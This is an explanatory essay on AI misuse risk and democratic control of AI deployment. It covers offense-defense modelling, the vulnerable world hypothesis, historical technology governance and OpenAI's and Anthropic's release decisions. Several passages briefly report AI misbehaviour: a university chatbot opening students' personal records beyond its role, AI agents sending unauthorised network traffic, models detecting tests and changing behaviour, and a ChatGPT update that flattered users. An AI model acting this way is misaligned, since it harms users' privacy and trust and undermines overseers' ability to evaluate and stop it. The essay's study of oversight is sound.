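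In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change", and that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. Recursive self-improvement is now the first item on their research agenda, although they still see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

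This is a partial reversal. Dramatic reform of institutions differs from drastic limits on AI, and the three still think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they still have doubts about non-proliferation. But a government that used the 2025 essay to justify doing nothing could not cite their current views in support.

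Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents, the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree with them about where AI is heading. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will stop mattering. If that is right, there would be very little time to update defences designed around current models. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI but may still be right about policy. It holds that society mustn't slow down its defences precisely because AI is abnormal.

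### When better tools help both sides

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that when attackers and defenders both get a better tool, which side gains more can change as both invest more. A wall along half of a country's border gives little protection, because an invader can go around it. Building the other half makes the wall much more than twice as useful. Germany exploited such a gap when it invaded France in 1940, since the French fortifications known as the Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

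Their model of software flaws follows similar reasoning. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D. Each searches at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. A share (N − D) / N of the flaws is still open, so the attacker can expect to have this many it can use:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The formula holds until one side has found every flaw. The middle column of the table applies it to a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column is the same, except that defenders repair only 60% of the flaws they find before an attack.

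| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only one flaw, they will rarely find the same one, so attackers can use nearly every flaw they find. Rescorla argued in 2005 that this was the usual situation, so more searching by both sides would help attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree for cases where both sides search little. But once each side finds more than half the flaws, their searches overlap so much that the number of flaws attackers can use falls, and it reaches zero when defenders have found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

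The last column suggests that much depends on repairs. When 60% of flaws are repaired in time, the attacker's total barely falls after its peak, and an attacker who finds every flaw can still use four of them.

The same formula can be used to estimate the value of a head start. If defenders have found and repaired eight of ten flaws while attackers with weaker tools have found four, the attackers have 0.8 usable flaws on average. Once a similar model becomes public and attackers also find eight, this doubles to 1.6. If the defenders have used the delay to find and repair the last two flaws, the attackers have none. Early access under a scheme like Project Glasswing therefore helps most when defenders can repair nearly all the flaws.

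The model holds the number of flaws fixed, but in practice programmers add new flaws as they write new code, which helps attackers. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that automated tools may find more of the same flaws than people searching in their own ways. This would help defenders by making an attacker's discoveries less likely to be new.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern only where defenders who invest enough can cover every point an attacker might choose and stop any attack there. They doubt that missile defence could ever reach that stage. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. Out of ten missiles, about two get through. If both sides invest more and there are 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, about 20 get through.

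They left phishing and pathogens to later research. Phishing looks more like the missile case than the software case. A filter that stops 99% of scam emails lets through 10,000 out of a million, and if scammers send three million, it lets through 30,000 unless it improves. Pathogens may be worse for defenders, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed with a software update. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment help, but making and distributing them takes time, however good the AI is.

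A more basic criticism, made in *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that technologies have no fixed tendency to help attackers or defenders, and that their effect depends mainly on strategy and politics. Anti-missile systems, for example, are defensive but can frighten a rival into building more missiles. This objection is serious for war between states but matters less for fraudsters and extortionists, who are not negotiating with anyone. The post itself makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology.

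### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for the opposite view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has been a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to careful policy, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

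He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anybody could make a nuclear explosion from ordinary household materials. Governments could hardly have banned all of those materials, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and more cities would have followed. In reality, nuclear weapons require scarce materials, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

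Applied to misuse, the argument has four premises:

1. If people keep inventing things, they may discover a capability that lets a small group cause mass destruction cheaply.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even at the cost of their own lives.
3. States currently can't watch and stop individuals reliably enough to prevent every such attempt, and no world authority can make all states do so.
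4. Defences against this capability might arrive too late, or never.

The discovery would therefore make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless those conditions changed. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no such ball, but not to have shown that it contains one.

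Some invented numbers show why a very small group matters. If one person in 100 million were willing and able to use such a weapon, there would be 80 of them in a world of eight billion. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 55% a year. If the police stopped nine out of ten of them before they could act, the chance would fall to about 8% a year but would still reach 55% over a decade. That is why Bostrom discusses preventive policing on a scale that no free society has accepted, including constant electronic surveillance of everyone.

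*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to AI. Nuclear and biological weapons have stayed with a few states because of large technical, financial and logistical difficulties, and non-proliferation efforts have helped. The post warns that powerful AI could remove some of those difficulties for many more people. If it did, the past success of nuclear controls would be a poor guide to the future, because those controls depended on barriers that no longer existed.

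The most obvious objection is that a cheap capability for mass destruction is still hypothetical. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a simulated company network, which is alarming but far short of killing a billion people. The laboratory trial with novices provides no evidence of such a capability either, although it can't rule one out in later models.

Critics can also object that the argument treats danger as a property of the invention alone, when it also depends on what else people have invented by then. A new pathogen would do less damage in a world with rapid vaccines and clean indoor air. Bostrom could reply that a catastrophe might happen in the months before those defences work. Both sides can cite the software model, which predicts danger at middling levels of investment and relative safety at high ones, because a civilisation has to pass through the dangerous levels to reach the safer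 ones.

People worry more about the remedy, stronger surveillance and world government, than about the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable. A state that can watch everyone can use that power to persecute people, and Bostrom recognises that these measures could make tyranny more likely. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to AI non-proliferation also applies here, because each new dual-use technology would justify another permanent increase in state power, with no obvious point at which to stop. These objections don't refute the hypothesis, since the world could be vulnerable even if the only effective remedy were worse than the risk.

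Assessing current models doesn't require accepting or rejecting the whole theory. Its more modest implication is that a long record of surviving new technologies is poor evidence about a technology with different features. If only a shortage of skilled people has prevented a certain kind of attack, and a model supplies the skill, the past record no longer applies to that attack.

### Facts and tolerable risk

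Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones, how many flaws remain unpatched after a fix is available, and whether new models help people in a laboratory. They can also test whether attackers and defenders who use the same model find the same flaws. The dispute about recursive self-improvement is also factual, but the evidence that settles it may arrive too late to be much use. People could act on AI Futures Project's forecast of two to ten years, or ignore it, long before it could turn out wrong.

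Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose all sides agreed that publishing a model's weights would create a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, and would also give thousands of hospitals and small firms a tool they couldn't otherwise afford. One person could reasonably refuse to take that chance with other people's lives, while another could reasonably refuse to deprive the hospitals and firms of the tool to avoid an unlikely disaster. People who agreed on the forecasts could also disagree about how much surveillance of innocent users is acceptable to catch one dangerous customer.

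Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favours strong restrictions to say in advance how far they would go, including whether they would ban open weights, require approval for each new model, or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. This is a fair demand, and supporters of resilience should also say how much damage they would accept while hospitals and power grids strengthen their defences, and what they would do if a model appeared for which no downstream defence was ready.

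## What democratic control of a technology means

When people agree about what a model can do but not about how much risk is tolerable, somebody still has to decide whether to deploy it. Under democratic control, whoever decides acts for the public and answers to it. The public needn't vote on every release, but the decision has to meet four conditions:

1. The public has authorised whoever decides, through an election, a referendum or a law that an elected legislature passed.
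2. People outside the organisation that wants to deploy the technology have enough information to judge the decision, including what went wrong in tests.
3. Opponents have a real chance to contest the decision, before somebody who is free to agree with them.
4. Somebody who answers to the public has the power to stop the deployment or reverse it, even if the deployer objects.

Ordinary institutions can come close to this. The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its powers over medical devices. Manufacturers submit evidence to the agency, expert committees discuss it in public, and the agency can issue recalls or withdraw its permission. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, without a public vote on any of them. One analyst, Rost (2026), judges the FDA's accountability to be "strong" in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost rates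 the arrangements for COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, lower, as "strained", partly because trade secrecy keeps defendants from inspecting it.

An institution can also meet the conditions to different degrees, so a scale describes democratic control better than a yes-or-no judgement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a scale for AI decisions, called "Democracy Levels".

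Since nobody can recall open weights, public control over an open model has to come before its release.

### Accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives accountability a narrow, testable meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

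Suppose fraudsters made heavy use of a newly released model. Its developer would be accountable to a parliamentary committee if it had to hand over its test results (information), defend its decision to release the model (debate) and face consequences if the committee found the defence inadequate (judgement). The consequences could be a fine, a resignation, damaging publicity or a veto on the next decision. The committee needn't impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone, but can expose bad conduct and leave parliament to act on it. The developer can also be accountable without being punished, as long as it knows that it might be.

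A company that publishes a safety report on its website is transparent, but it is accountable in Bovens's sense only if a specific body can question it about the report. Consultation isn't accountability in this sense either, because people give their views before the decision and then have no power to judge how the decision-maker used those views.

Bovens wrote about the European Union, and accountability as he defines it doesn't by itself make a decision democratic. A chief executive can be fully accountable to shareholders, who receive reports, ask questions and can remove the executive, while the people whom fraudsters cheat have no forum in which to do the same. Accountability also works mostly after the event. That may be enough for fraud, where a company can learn from early cases and tighten its safeguards. It is much less useful for open weights or a rare catastrophe, because explaining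 the decision afterwards doesn't undo the release or the harm.

### Someone who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) defines control in a way that addresses this timing problem. It requires an identifiable person or institution that can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Whoever holds this power must also answer for failing to use it.

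One paper separates technical control, meaning whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, meaning whether somebody has the authority, information, independence and time to decide to stop it. A shutdown switch is little use if every employee who could press it needs the chief executive's permission. The paper asks companies to name the person responsible for each decision and to show that a stop has worked in practice or in an observed test. It found no leading AI company that had described anyone outside the company who could stop a system.

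Outsiders also have trouble detecting problems. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault and made no official record, since no rule required one. The auditor knew about it only because the university had volunteered for an audit. Insiders can also be slow to understand a problem. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

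Giving an institution legal powers doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about it for years. But the regulator never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

This definition improves on accountability by requiring that someone be able to stop the technology in time. However, a minister in a one-party state could satisfy it, and so could a safety officer appointed by the company's own board. Such control is democratic only when the public has authorised the person who holds it and can contest what that person does.

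### Access, state power and consultation

Politicians and companies use "democratic" for several arrangements that may leave the public with no control. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) finds that people who call for democratisation may want to spread the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance, and that these goals can conflict. It warns in particular against equating democratisation with wider access.

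Stability AI's 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion was democratic in the sense that anyone could use it. But one company made that decision on behalf of everyone who might later appear in a fake sexual image.

Government control differs from democratic control, because a government can direct a technology in secret or under a law that no court may review. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) sets a minimum standard for a state's own use of AI, which it calls "weak" democratic control. The public must know which systems the state uses, the state must use them under valid laws that voters can influence, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. "Strong" democratic control would also cover private AI, including decisions about whether to use it at all in some parts of life. Any account of misuse needs the weak version too, because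 governments can also misuse AI.

Public consultation, which some AI companies have tried, can improve a decision. Tech Policy Press published a more demanding idea of participation, in which people have an "informed, meaningful, and powerful say over technology". Most consultations give people a say that is informed and meaningful at best, but not powerful. If the organiser can ignore the answers without explaining itself to anyone, the participants are only advising it and don't control the decision.

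### Public ownership and the Sanders plan

Public ownership comes closer to control, because owners can vote. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a half stake in the country's largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to Fortune (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, and an annual payout of 5% would give everyone in America just over $1,000.

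Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use their voting shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people".

*Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin before the bill appeared, objects that who holds the shares and who decides how to use the technology are separate questions, and that the left often treats an answer to the first as an answer to both. People who agree on sharing the profits can still disagree about who should be able to stop a release. The article points out that President Trump has also made the case for a large public stake. So has Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though he told the senator that he couldn't support 50%, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and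 Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*.

The objection is right about ownership, but the Sanders plan does more than transfer shares. Elected politicians would choose the commissioners, giving the commissioners an indirect public mandate. The commissioners might also have real power to stop a deployment, but managers and boards usually decide when to release a product, so that power would depend heavily on the equal representation on each board that the senator also wants. The plan is weaker on public access to information and on ways to challenge decisions. Board seats would let the commissioners see test results but wouldn't automatically give anyone else access, and the senator's announcement describes no way for a victim of misuse to challenge the commission.

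Jacobin goes further and would not leave AI to elected officials at all. Its starting point is whom AI affects and how deeply. This approach makes sense for a workplace, where a few hundred employees bear most of the consequences. But fraud and cyberattacks affect nearly everyone, and a legislature is the only existing body that everyone in a country has a vote in choosing.

A more serious difficulty is that ownership gives the public a reason to want the companies to grow. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) expect this incentive to push the government towards weaker rules and faster adoption. They cite Norway, where the state fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and argue that dependence on those companies has held back climate policy there. If blocking a dangerous but profitable AI model cut the American fund's value by a tenth,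 everyone's annual payment would fall by about $100.

Sanders and Schneier would use taxes to share the wealth, and have public institutions build AI models that compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that performs less well than the leading ones but whose makers disclose far more about how they built it. A public model could pressure companies to behave better, but it wouldn't prevent a fraudster from using a private one.

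### Genetic engineering: Asilomar and Cambridge

In the 1970s, people tried several ways of deciding about two technologies that frightened many of them: genetic engineering and nuclear power.

| Episode | Had the public authorised whoever decided? | Could outsiders find out and object? | Was there power to stop? | What did it do about misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar meeting, 1975 | No | Hardly | Only by consent among scientists | The organisers kept it off the agenda |
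| Cambridge review board, 1976–77 | Yes, through the city council | Yes | Yes, within the city | Nothing directly |
| Zwentendorf referendum, 1978 | Yes, by direct vote | Yes | Yes, within Austria | Nothing directly |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, until 1975 | Yes, through Congress | With difficulty | Yes, but the agency also promoted reactors | It guarded nuclear material and also made weapons |
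| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from 1975 | Yes, through Congress | Through public hearings | Yes | It guards civilian material against theft and sabotage |

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, often different species. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments because the work might create dangerous organisms. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume.

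In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg chose the participants in the Asilomar meeting himself. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until it ended. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer pause, but the participants never formally discussed it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

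The scientists agreed on safety rules that matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger, and the US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. This was impressive self-restraint by a profession, but it was not democratic control, because nobody outside the profession had authorised the participants or could overrule them.

The Asilomar meeting did even less about misuse. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that David Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and in the same speech excluded the subject from discussion. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against building altered microbes for military purposes. The organisers left that out, and Baltimore explained that participants disagreed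 about whether it was a practical question or one about freedom of inquiry. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, treating the problem as technical also helped justify leaving the decision to scientists, because only they could solve it.

Wider participation at Asilomar would not have stopped the worst misuse, because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make biological weapons with recombinant DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting, banned such weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states organised. The treaty had the governmental authority that Asilomar lacked, but it set up no inspections, so other countries couldn't find out that the Soviet Union was breaking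 it.

*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate after Asilomar moved to regulation and the public's part in it. In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments. The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer, a former city councillor and a businessman, who chaired it.

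The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over several months. It heard scientists on both sides and had them cross-examine each other in a mock trial. In January 1977 its members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the national guidelines, with extra safeguards and a permanent city committee to oversee it. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February and banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

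Cambridge met all four conditions, at least within the city limits. Some people had expected frightened residents to ban the work, but they didn't, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. However, the residents were worried about organisms escaping from a laboratory, and they had no way to deal with a hostile government that made dangerous organisms deliberately.

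### Nuclear power: Zwentendorf and the Atomic Energy Commission

Austria went further and let the whole electorate decide whether to open its first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. In the referendum on 5 November 1978, about 50.5% voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the next month, and Zwentendorf never opened.

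The Austrian referendum is unusually clear proof that a public can stop an expensive technology against its government's wishes. The voters' reasons are less clear. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. The vote also came after the country had paid to build the plant, when refusing it cost the most. It applied only in Austria, while neighbouring countries continued to run reactors whose accidents could affect Austrians. The referendum was about accidents, waste and energy. International inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which Austria had already joined, addressed the risk that somebody would divert nuclear material to make a bomb.

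From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress had authorised it and could question it, but the commission had reasons to play down bad news about reactors. Public hearings in the early 1970s revealed that some of its own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work.

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while a separate agency took over research and weapons. The regulator also received an explicit duty to protect civilian nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. This is the only one of these episodes in which a public body received a standing duty to prevent misuse. But the reform did not limit the US government's own use of nuclear material, and its weapons programme continued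 under the other agency.

These cases are good evidence that ordinary people and their representatives can decide about technical risks. But most of the cases were about accidents, so they provide little evidence that such decisions reduce misuse.

### The case for democratic control

Misuse of a chatbot can harm people who have never used one, for example when a criminal uses it to steal their savings. Customers can refuse a product they think is dangerous, but the victims of misuse can't, and the company can't learn from its sales how much risk they would accept. Whoever decides whether to release the product therefore decides how much risk to impose on people who have had no say. Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that those who take part in, use or are affected by an activity ought to control it.

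Taken literally, the principle would give almost everyone on Earth a vote on each American model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that states won't give votes to foreigners and that nobody can say exactly who is affected. People also routinely impose small risks on one another without asking, for example by driving, but they do so under speed limits and licensing rules that elected governments made and voters can change. So the principle supports public rules for deployment more than it supports asking every affected person.

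The other main argument is about power. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that people should have a say even if it doesn't improve outcomes, because otherwise they are not the equals of those who decide. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who saw domination as a main form of injustice. On this view, a company that wisely restricts a dangerous model still has power over other people that needs justifying, because they depend on its continued good judgement.

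Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the algorithm didn't make people think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. The chance to object may itself have made the process seem fairer, or people may have seen that they couldn't improve on the result, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge. The experiment measured whether people felt the process was fair, not whether it actually was.

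### Objections and replies

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it creates injustices, produces moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

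Most of this is compatible with the four conditions, which an agency like the FDA can come close to meeting without citizens' assemblies. The charge of duplication depends on whether an existing agency can already stop a dangerous release. If one can, a new agency would add little. The point about legitimacy is harder to settle. Perhaps a company needs no public mandate to release a model, because it isn't ordering anyone to do anything. But few people think a factory's owners alone should decide how much it may discharge into a river, even though the factory doesn't give orders either. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as mistaken but grant that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

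People without expertise can learn enough to make decisions about a technology, as Cambridge's residents did by hearing experts who disagreed with each other. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that a panel that hears only one set of experts can fall under their influence. Users also notice things that experts miss. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, about a week after people began complaining that it flattered them and validated conspiracy theories. OpenAI hadn't spotted the problem in advance.

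Security is harder for the public to judge than flattery. A panel can't publish the details of unfixed software flaws without helping attackers, so the public has to rely on a smaller body with access to secrets. Even that body may struggle, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, as Rost points out. Realistically, experts would estimate the danger, and somebody with a public mandate would decide how much of it to accept.

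Democratic procedures are also slow. Cambridge took seven months from the pause to the final law. AISI put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill, so a review of that length could use up the entire lead. Cambridge had time because it had stopped the riskier work first, whereas a pause at one AI company doesn't stop its rivals. It would be better for legislatures to deliberate in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level, and a legislature could similarly choose a test result above which a model needs approval, so that an agency would only have to check the result. This doesn't work for unforeseen dangers, which would require giving somebody emergency powers and a duty to justify using them soon afterwards.

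An industry may capture its regulator, as critics said had happened with the Atomic Energy Commission. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the more recent case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. They judge supervisors' independence by who can dismiss them and who pays their pensions, and they suggest a pooled fund so that no AI company pays its own inspectors. The risk of capture is a weak argument for leaving decisions to the companies, because they would then judge their own products openly. But a captured regulator can be worse than none in one respect, because its approval reassures people who might otherwise have been careful.

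The most troubling objection is that a majority may want the harmful use. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against an idea of democracy in which a majority's supposedly true values justify pressuring minorities to conform. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a country where both main parties support unlawful surveillance of a racial minority. Its elections could be technically free yet give that minority no real choice.

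Part of the reply is that an election meets only one of the four conditions. People under surveillance must also be able to learn about it and challenge it before a court that can order it to stop. That protection fails if the judges agree with the majority or the government ignores their rulings. A company that refused to supply the surveillance system might then protect the minority better than any public body. This is a good reason not to give a government unlimited power over AI companies.

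## Decisions by AI companies and public input into them

For now, AI companies make most deployment decisions themselves. Their staff test new models, their managers decide who may use them, and most of the bodies that can overrule those managers belong to the same corporate structure.

### From test results to a release

Under OpenAI's main rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, staff test a model for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Management then decides, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation can overrule it. The company now also requires a review when a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to OpenAI's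 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical threshold in the company's framework before OpenAI had written safeguards for Critical models, which it was supposed to do before any model got that far. OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025. In August 2026 the company suspected that Astra might be Critical, slowed its training work and promised new safeguards, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. The framework still hadn't changed when Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed it that month. OpenAI was protecting Astra with measures such as isolated testing and extra monitoring, but it was choosing them as it went along, so nobody could check them against a standard set in advance.

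The coalition also found that OpenAI has a second, weaker set of rules, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalise the company for breaking these rules, but the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical appears only in the older framework, where a breach doesn't carry the same legal risk.

The procedure also depends on who does the testing. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work to other teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Either way, no one outside the company had a say in the change.

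### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard about Claude Mythos through a leak. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, human error and a badly configured publishing system exposed an Anthropic blog post warning of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April 2026.

Anthropic did not say in that announcement who decided to withhold Mythos Preview. No cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy required the decision, because the company had removed that category from the policy two months earlier. It withheld the model because it judged the danger too great, and other managers could have judged differently.

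Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip companies (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, Apple and Cisco. It also admitted about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Most of these were obvious choices because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was choosing some of its own business partners.

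Anthropic committed $100 million in credit for using Mythos Preview and a further $4 million in cash for groups that support open-source software. Partners who wanted to keep using the model afterwards would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to it and $125 per million it produced. Free credit is a common way to win customers, but this credit also did some good. By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

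Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. It picked organisations whose software an attacker could use to do the most damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives the lowest priority to organisations such as a small hospital with its own software. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such capabilities. In October it announced that Project Glasswing's members would move to the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

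Within weeks of the launch, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models despite the controls, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. This isn't evidence that anyone used the models to attack a real target. But the low estimates of harm under restricted access assume that vetting keeps out nearly everyone who shouldn't have access, which it apparently failed to do here.

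Just Security's larger complaint is that no regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone. The European Union's AI Act already required developers to reduce serious risks, but officials couldn't enforce those rules until August, and companies still had discretion over how much risk was acceptable. An organisation that Anthropic refused access to the model could only ask the company to reconsider.

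The decision was probably a good one, but it met almost none of the conditions for democratic control. No election or law had authorised Anthropic to choose which organisations could protect themselves first. Outsiders got a good deal of information about the model, but only after the company had decided. They could lobby for access but could not challenge the policy before an independent body, and Anthropic kept the power to reverse it.

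### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Each company has added a body meant to give that duty practical effect.

Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and choose new members themselves. The trustees select and remove a share of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this share was designed to grow into a majority. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to join six other directors, Anthropic announced. The trustees hold a special class of shares, which also entitles them to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate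 Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

Trustees gain nothing if a dangerous model sells well, so they are better placed than investors to object to it. However, they cannot block a release themselves. If the board wanted to release a model the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could only replace the directors they had appointed and hope that the new ones acted in time. That could work for a public service, which the company can shut down after release, but not for open weights, because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

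*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a rule that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. "Powerless" is too strong now that the trust has appointed most of the board. But if the rule still stands, investors acting together have final control over the trust's powers.

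The trust isn't a democratic body either. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026), but as a trustee he answers to no electorate.

### The OpenAI foundation and the attorneys general

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and American states supervise charities, elected officials had a say in its structure that they never had in Anthropic's. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. After a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, dropped her objections to a revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had agreed on his own conditions with the company the day before.

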